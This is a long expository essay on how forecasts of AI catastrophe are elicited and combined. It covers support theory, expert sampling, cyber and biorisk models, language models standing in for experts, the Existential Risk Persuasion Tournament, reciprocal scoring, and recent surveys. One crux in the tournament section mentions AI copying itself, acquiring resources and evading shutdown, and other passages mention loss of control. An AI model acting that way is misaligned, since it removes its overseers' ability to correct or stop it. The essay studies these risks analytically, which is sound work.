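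An argument with only one or two premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events really do need many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This was no higher than the result of the longer argument, but that is only weak evidence that the extra premises hadn't lowered his estimate, because he already knew the earlier result and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent.

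### More routes, higher numbers

Dividing an outcome into alternative routes tends to have the opposite effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in their "support theory" of 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support, which depends on the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

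s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for a description. If A covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then a person who considers them separately usually finds at least as much support in total:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In one of their experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Other students gave averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for any other natural cause, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average rose from 32% for the whole category to 53% for the sum of its parts. More than nine in ten deaths were natural, so splitting the categories made the estimates more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones.

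Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 19. The judged probability of a catastrophe is 1/20, or 5%. An analyst then replaces "an AI catastrophe" with four routes to one: a loss of control, an engineered virus, a war between automated armies and the collapse of power grids. If each has a support of 0.6, the total is 2.4 and the probability rises to 2.4/21.4, or about 11%. If the analyst also spells out the ways things could go well, and this doubles the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 38, the probability falls to 2.4/40.4, or about 6%.

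An analyst can push the answer in either direction by choosing the format, even though the person's information about AI stays the same. Carlsmith's report describes a single route to catastrophe in detail, while a critic who thinks there are many routes would list them. Giving different versions of the question to different groups would at least show how much the format affects the answer. It would not show which version is right, because a list of routes may remind people of real dangers they had forgotten or make far-fetched ones seem likely.

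### Drawing each step from a different person

An analyst who has several people's probabilities for the same steps also has to decide how to combine them. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord dealt with a similar problem in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when common estimates imply many civilisations. To estimate the number of civilisations, they drew a value for each factor from the range of expert opinion, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The average number could be large even though many draws implied that we are alone.

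An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk applied the method to steps like Carlsmith's, using answers from 42 readers of online forums. A computer picked one person's answer for each step and multiplied the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. The mean of the products was 9.6%, but about half were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty was above 50%. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean of the odds. A few high values raise this kind of mean much less than they raise an ordinary one.

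A smaller example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a chain has three steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% probability while another gives each 10%. For every step, the computer picks one of the two experts at random.

| Answers drawn | Chance of this draw | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two of 90%, one of 10% | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One of 90%, two of 10% | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
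| 10%, 10%, 10% | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Half of the draws give 0.9% or less, while the mean is 12.5%. A single low answer makes the whole product small, because the other probabilities can't be greater than 1 and so can't raise it.

Decisions that depend on expected losses need the mean. Suppose the table describes how likely each level of risk is, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would certainly prevent a loss of $20 billion. The expected loss without it is

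$20 billion × (72.9% + 3 × 8.1% + 3 × 0.9% + 0.1%) / 8 = $2.5 billion,

so the safeguard is worth buying. Someone who used 0.9% as the risk would expect to lose only $180 million and would turn it down. The spread is useful for a different decision, which is whether to pay for research first. If a study could show that the risk is really 0.9%, the buyer could save the $1 billion.

Some forecasters prefer to merge several people's forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds. This rule is for deciding how far to trust each person. It does not justify ignoring the high-risk cases once the analyst has decided how likely they are.

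The sampling method has a more serious problem, because it mixes answers from people who disagree about the whole subject. In the example, one expert's answers imply a 72.9% chance of catastrophe and the other's imply 0.1%. Keeping each expert's answers together and weighting the two experts equally gives a mean of 36.5%, nearly three times the figure from the mixed draws. In the contest essay's survey, multiplying each person's own answers gave a mean of 17.3% instead of 9.6%, though unanswered questions may explain part of the difference. The geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

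The same arithmetic applies to one person who doesn't know whether the world is dangerous or safe. If the steps are all likely in a dangerous world and unlikely in a safe one, then if the first step happens, that is evidence that the world is dangerous, and the probabilities of the later steps should go up. A person who says 50% for each of the three steps has ignored that evidence, much as Silver did, and gets a 12.5% probability of catastrophe instead of 36.5%.

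### From a test score to a cyberattack

Shorter chains about smaller harms avoid some of these problems, and part of the evidence for them is countable. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the frequency of an event, the probability that it leads to harm and the size of the harm. For cyberattacks, this becomes

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

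As a hypothetical example, if 100 attackers each try five times a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, they cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI increases each of these four factors by a fifth, the total more than doubles, to $20.7 million.

The risk model accounts for AI through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An early version of the method appeared in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), the experts in that study saw hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest an AI model could solve and estimated the chance that someone using that AI model would succeed in developing malware. They were told to assume that the chance without AI was 25%.

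Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine attack scenarios. They divided each attack into steps and asked for the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and used the IDEA protocol on one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. A language model supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

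The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. A few very high combinations accounted for much of the expected damage, which skewed the distribution of total risk so much that its mean lay above the middle half of the results. The team drew all the factors in each simulation from a single expert, which avoids the mixing problem in the contest essay.

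In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with none. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The team attributed this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But the model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the shape of the model's ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

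### From a laboratory test to an epidemic

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates of biological risk from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments). It mainly asked them for the yearly chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if that AI capability came with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

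Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level on the test before 2030. Tests with the study's partners showed that a model OpenAI released in April 2025 had already reached it. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by several years on the part of the forecast that could be checked. This error doesn't show that their 1.5% is too high or too low, because judging what AI can do is a different skill from judging what terrorists would do with it. But the fivefold increase depends entirely on the link between a test score and an epidemic, and no data exist for that link.

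### Language models in place of experts

A single cyberattack scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert, along with ranges and reasons. Few people know both AI and the relevant field, so researchers have started using language models as stand-ins. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated expert estimates as an obstacle to risk modeling and validation as an open question. It also points out that the reactor methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. Perfect estimates from a language model would not solve that problem, because they would cover only the failures someone had listed.

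In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues also put the nine experts' questions about ransomware to a language model, which they had play five different specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the model were 70% too low on the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage, its estimate of yearly damage would be 97% too low. In some cases, the humans' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were more than ten times the model's.

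The language model also failed a consistency test. Its estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes lower for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although its instructions stated that such a system could also solve all the easier tasks. The five simulated specialists' estimates were closer together than the human experts' were, but this may mean little because a single model produced all five.

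Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on questions with known answers. (Fritz is also a co-author of the cyber study.) Five simulated experts saw the scores of various AI systems on a set of hacking tests and had to predict another system's score. The two leading models' predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the tests, the correlations became weak or negative. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test, so the models predicted scores much better than they estimated their own uncertainty.

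The researchers also repeated three studies with human experts, including the 2019 one on ice sheets, and found that the models and humans agreed on most quantities. They differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. In the ransomware study, a persistent gap between the humans and the models arose because it was unclear what the question assumed. After the researchers reworded it, the models' estimates became consistent. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives a meaningless result if people assume different conditions, so an easy way to find such ambiguities is useful even to an analyst who doesn't trust the models' numbers.

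Predicting one system's score from the scores of similar systems mostly means interpolating between known values, whereas every question about an unprecedented catastrophe requires extrapolating beyond what has been observed. On one of the three sets of tests, the simulated experts made their largest error on a system that had outperformed all the others, where they had to extrapolate beyond the scores they had seen.

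## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that people can give useful probabilities for wars and elections. But tournaments score forecasts against events, which nobody can do for a forecast of human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) considered ordinary tournaments a poor fit for such risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-term events indicate what will happen in the long run. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a tournament that tried to avoid this problem by rewarding people for persuading each other and for predicting each other's answers.

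### The participants and their answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure, in which participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions online with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists, and then joined groups that mixed the two. They gave individual forecasts throughout and did not have to reach a consensus.

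The best known of the 59 questions concern catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) points out that the Black Death would not count as a catastrophe, because it took decades to kill about a fifth of humanity.

Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI. The forecasts come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists.

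| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The participants stopped revising the forecasts in the table on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their median for 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'.

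Individual estimates differed far more than the medians did. The highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some participants answered exactly zero. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The institute published 95% intervals for the medians. For the superforecasters' total extinction risk, the top of the interval was only about twice the bottom, but the interval's width reflects how precisely the 88 answers determine the median, not how confident the forecasters were.

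The medians also don't add up. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, about 0.012% for pathogens and 0.004% for non-human causes such as asteroids. These total 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians need not add up even if each person's estimates are consistent, and people may have had other causes in mind. But the gap is in the opposite direction from Tversky and Koehler's experiments, where the probabilities people gave for the parts added up to more than the probability they gave for the whole.

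### Four months of discussion

The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), find this puzzling if people were weighing the evidence as probability theory prescribes, because each side had an incentive to share its best arguments. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades.

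As evidence for this explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future. But the first finding doesn't require this explanation, because someone who thinks that only much more capable AI systems will be dangerous should also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100.

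The discussion was also less thorough than its four-month length suggests. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, complained that the organisers had participants debate too many questions. They asked him to concentrate on at least 15, but he would have preferred to debate a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the specialists he met. Another participant, whose teammates mostly went by anonymous usernames, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. He often waited more than a week for comments on his notes, and by then he had forgotten the subject.

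About half of the specialists (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on extinction risks, while 9% of the superforecasters had. The specialists' median therefore comes from people willing to spend months debating extinction risks, and specialists who declined may well have been less worried.

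People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggests that participants may disagree about how fragile the world is, which would affect their estimates of every risk. Differences in how people use small probabilities could produce the same pattern. Someone who rarely uses probabilities below 1% will give higher answers for all three risks than someone comfortable with 1 in 100,000, even if the two expect much the same future.

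### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say. The closer these predictions came, the higher the score. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested this method the year before in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They trace the idea partly to Keynes, who compared investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

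In the version they recommend, the organiser divides forecasters into two teams, and each person's prize grows as their answer approaches the other team's median. Suppose that a forecaster believes a risk is 3% but expects the other team to settle on 1%. If the forecaster cares about being right as well as about the prize, the best answer f minimises

α(f − 3)² + π(f − 1)²,

where α is the weight on the truth and π is the weight on the prize. The solution is

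f = (3α + π) / (α + π).

A forecaster who cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth answers 1.5%, and one who cares only about the prize answers 1%.

The mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use avoids this problem by assuming that each forecaster has an unbiased clue to the truth and expects everyone else's clue to be unbiased too. A forecaster whose own research points to 3% then expects the others to average 3%, so 3% is both the honest answer and the best one for winning the prize. The participants in the 2022 tournament had little reason to expect such agreement, because they knew that superforecasters and specialists disagreed. The organisers asked for each participant's own forecast separately, which removed the reason to shade it but also meant that its accuracy was not directly rewarded.

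Forecasters can also be rewarded for agreeing when none of them is right. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If all of them answer 0, none can gain by switching alone, and the same is true of the other two numbers.

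Karger and colleagues' remedy is to include someone who always works hard and make sure the others know it. If Anna is certain to do the modelling, Bob and Charlie have to do it too in order to match her answer. This ensures effort but not accuracy, because three diligent people who learned the same mistaken theory will also agree.

A forecaster may even score worse by knowing more than everyone else. If Anna finds an important article in a language that few people read, she should ignore it unless she expects others to find it. Someone is more likely to find it if the other team is large. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

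The validation study used questions whose forecasts could be checked against actual outcomes. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast the values of ten quantities on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win $100 for being close to the actual outcomes, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third took part in a random draw for the same prizes.

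| Prize depended on | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The scores are in standard deviations from the average of the third group, which had no reason to be accurate, and lower is better. On their middle estimates, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as people who tried to match reality. They did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole distribution. Both groups clearly beat the third, so reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring does.

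These questions, however, resolved within a month and concerned quantities that anyone could look up. The easiest way to predict a superforecaster's answer about the oil price is to look up the current price and think about where it will go. For AI extinction, there is no such shared evidence to guide people towards the truth, and the easiest way to predict superforecasters' answers may be to know some of them personally. In a second study, two panels of skilled forecasters predicted how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and their answers converged. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than convergence usually is, because the forecasters could win prizes for converging.

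In the 2022 tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of disaster. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of the AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. Hadshar suggests giving the high scorers more weight if reciprocal scores reflect general accuracy. She also notes that superforecasters and specialists predicted specialists' forecasts about equally well, and that superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

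### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed members of the public. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median respondent said 5%. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million (another summary of the survey gives 1 in 30 million). The first answer is 750,000 times the second. An employee of the institute wrote in the comments on its announcement that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there.

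The two versions differed in both answer format and the use of examples, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. People who read the announcement offered both explanations. One is that people infer from the format alone how large their answer should be, because they see percentages in election forecasts, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in lotteries, where the probabilities are tiny. The other is that the examples could act as anchors, since a person who has just read about several one-in-a-million events has tiny numbers in mind. A test with four groups, combining each format with and without examples, would separate the two effects.

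The SRI interviewers had recommended fractions and familiar long shots to help people who cannot picture small probabilities. The survey suggests that these aids can also determine the answer. Respondents who had never thought about extinction may have picked a number that resembled the examples, so the lower figure is not obviously better. The higher figure looks no more reliable, because members of the public gave a median of 1% for extinction by nuclear war both by 2030 and by 2050, as though two more decades added nothing to the risk.

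Specialists and superforecasters answered in percentages. The institute's employee thought that the format probably affected them less, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to handling probabilities. This is plausible, and superforecasters did use very small numbers, such as their median of 0.0001% for 2030. But a smaller effect could still be large, since if answering in odds with examples lowered specialists' estimates by three orders of magnitude instead of six, their 3% for AI extinction would become roughly 1 in 33,000. Only an experiment on specialists could show how large the effect is for them, and the tournament did not include one.

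Karger said in a 2024 interview, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He thought the figures might be too high or too low but were still worth recording and comparing. The institute was working on the problem in 2023, and it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work when it published its analysis of the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

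### Sceptics and the concerned

The tournament had left open whether the two sides understood each other, so the institute brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023 to argue only about AI. It chose 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants who strongly disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

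The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this modest narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

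*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the project, considers several explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the explanation that the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers had hoped to trace the disagreement to what the two sides expected in the next few years, because events could then settle it.

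Participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Karger recalls that the sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Their estimate if it did not happen, x, then follows from the rules of probability:

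0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x ≈ 0.09%.

The sceptics would change their estimates tenfold if the outcome they considered unlikely occurred, but would barely change them otherwise. The organisers calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. The expected reduction is small partly because people who expected a test to bring them together would already have moved closer.

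Over longer periods the two groups agreed much more. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of the mental work that matters economically. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, and the concerned group saw 40%. But they expected very different timing. The median concerned participant thought that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic's date was 2450. (A later section considers what this does to the gap in their estimates for 2100.)

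They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The organisers found that two different starting points, which amount to different reference classes, lay behind these disputes. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was for large mammals when humans reached most continents. The concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

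For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers think participants would treat such a shift as a sign of important new evidence. That would be reasonable, but if each person waits for the others, a group can keep its opinion long after the evidence has changed.

### The record so far

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses 38 resolved questions out of the 172 forecast in 2022, a total that presumably counts different dates separately. The AI questions included scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (an exam covering many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

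| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results are not independent, because the same unexpectedly capable models did well on all four tests. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. Treating the table as a single piece of evidence favours them by a factor of between two and four.

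By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and here the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

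Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individuals from both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but they could not beat the mechanical rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favored the no-change rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beats the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

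The institute then checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero for all the risks, and none was statistically significant. So far, short-term accuracy gives no reason to trust the low estimates over the high ones, or the reverse.

Forecasts about AI may be a better guide to AI risk than forecasts about hydrogen, and their record has also favoured people who expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed predictions made over roughly the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what these leaders promise in six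 months arrives in six to 18 months.

His examples cover revenue, software tasks and mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI apparently solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof.

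Todd also scores his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The figure had reached 94% by September. He is not a neutral judge, since he had argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but such a large underestimate by one of the more bullish forecasters supports his main point. Most people correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

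Forecasters who underestimate the speed of AI progress do not necessarily underestimate its dangers to the same degree. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. If expectations of slow AI progress had been the main source of the disagreement, this assumption should have brought the groups close together, but it only reduced the ratio between their medians from about nine to six. A superforecaster who takes the recent surprises seriously should probably raise their estimate, but the tournament gives little reason to think they would raise it to the specialists' level.

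The clearest test of whether forecasting accuracy and risk estimates are correlated will come in 2030, when many more questions resolve. Even then, a group that predicted every AI benchmark correctly for eight years could be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems that reach those benchmarks.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has a different complaint about tournaments. Forecasters usually answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether losses will exceed a certain amount, but the harm depends on how large the losses are. For ordinary quantities like human height, knowing that a threshold has been passed is a good guide to size, because people over two metres tall are rarely much taller than that. For wars, pandemics and financial crashes, the worst losses can be many times larger than the threshold.

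Suppose that two insurers each face a 1% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year, and that beyond this point the chance of losing more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The average loss in the years that pass the threshold is then

$1 billion × α / (α − 1).

With α = 2, the average loss in a year that crosses the threshold is $2 billion, and such years contribute $20 million to the yearly expected loss. With α = 1.1, the average is $11 billion and the contribution is $110 million. A forecast of 1% is correct for both insurers, so it does not distinguish between them. A few dozen years of records would not reliably do so either, because most of the difference comes from the largest losses, which are also the rarest.

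Tetlock had written a paper with Taleb on this distinction in 2013. In 2022, after Taleb and two co-authors had attacked forecasting tournaments, Tetlock replied with Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, not to estimate extreme losses. That purpose required questions that resolve quickly. In their view the two approaches are complementary. Forecasters in tournaments try to detect as many real threats as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat to the whole system.

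This is a fair defence of the tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won. It applies less well to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which did ask about the most extreme losses. The organisers partly met the objection by using two thresholds, catastrophe and extinction, because comparing a forecaster's probabilities for each shows how much of the risk they assign to extinction. Extinction also limits the number of deaths, so a probability leaves out less about the size of the disaster than it does for the insurers. But the two probabilities don't show how severe a forecaster expects a catastrophe short of extinction to be. Someone who gives 2% for catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction might expect such a catastrophe to kill one person in nine or nearly everyone.

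## What expert panels and AI forecasters estimated from 2024 to 2026

Since the 2022 tournament, researchers have asked other groups how likely AI is to cause a disaster. The headline answers range from 0.3% to more than 20%, but much of that range comes from differences in the questions the groups were answering.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer privately over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that the institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Automating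 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses four language models instead of experts.

| Exercise | Event | Deadline | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 1,580 AI researchers | One questionnaire | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study | For each of 24 risks: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | September 2030 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Three rounds of private answers | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks, highest 21.5% |
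| LEAP, wave 9 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 and 2050 | An expert panel (339 members in 2025) | Repeated surveys | Median 0.3% and 2% |
| AIRO | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people | 2030 and 2050 | Four language models | Each model does its own research | Median 0.47% and 6% |

### Extinction or disempowerment, at any time

AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and respondents must decide what counts as disempowerment. Carlsmith had used a separate premise for whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

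According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Opinion probably changed less than that suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% across all wordings combined, and 26% of researchers gave at least a 25% chance.

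The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question. The second version adds "within the next 100 years". The third asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the medians were 5% for the general question, 5% with the time limit and 10% for loss of control. The general and loss-of-control estimates cannot both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have produced groups with similar views. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Here a single part received a higher estimate than the whole, whereas in Tversky and Koehler's experiments the sum of the parts did.

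The answers to two questions about automation differ even more. The researchers' median date for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while their median for the automation of every occupation was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should not come after the first, yet the researchers put it 56 years later. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the way the questions were asked may contribute. The researchers may have pictured work on a screen when they read "task" and a judge or a nurse when they read "occupation".

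In 2023 the gap between the two milestones was 69 years. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this gap look more reasonable than it is, because it describes the earlier milestone using a definition from a different survey: machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. If respondents had been asked about that milestone, a long gap would make sense, because the last few professions might take decades to automate.

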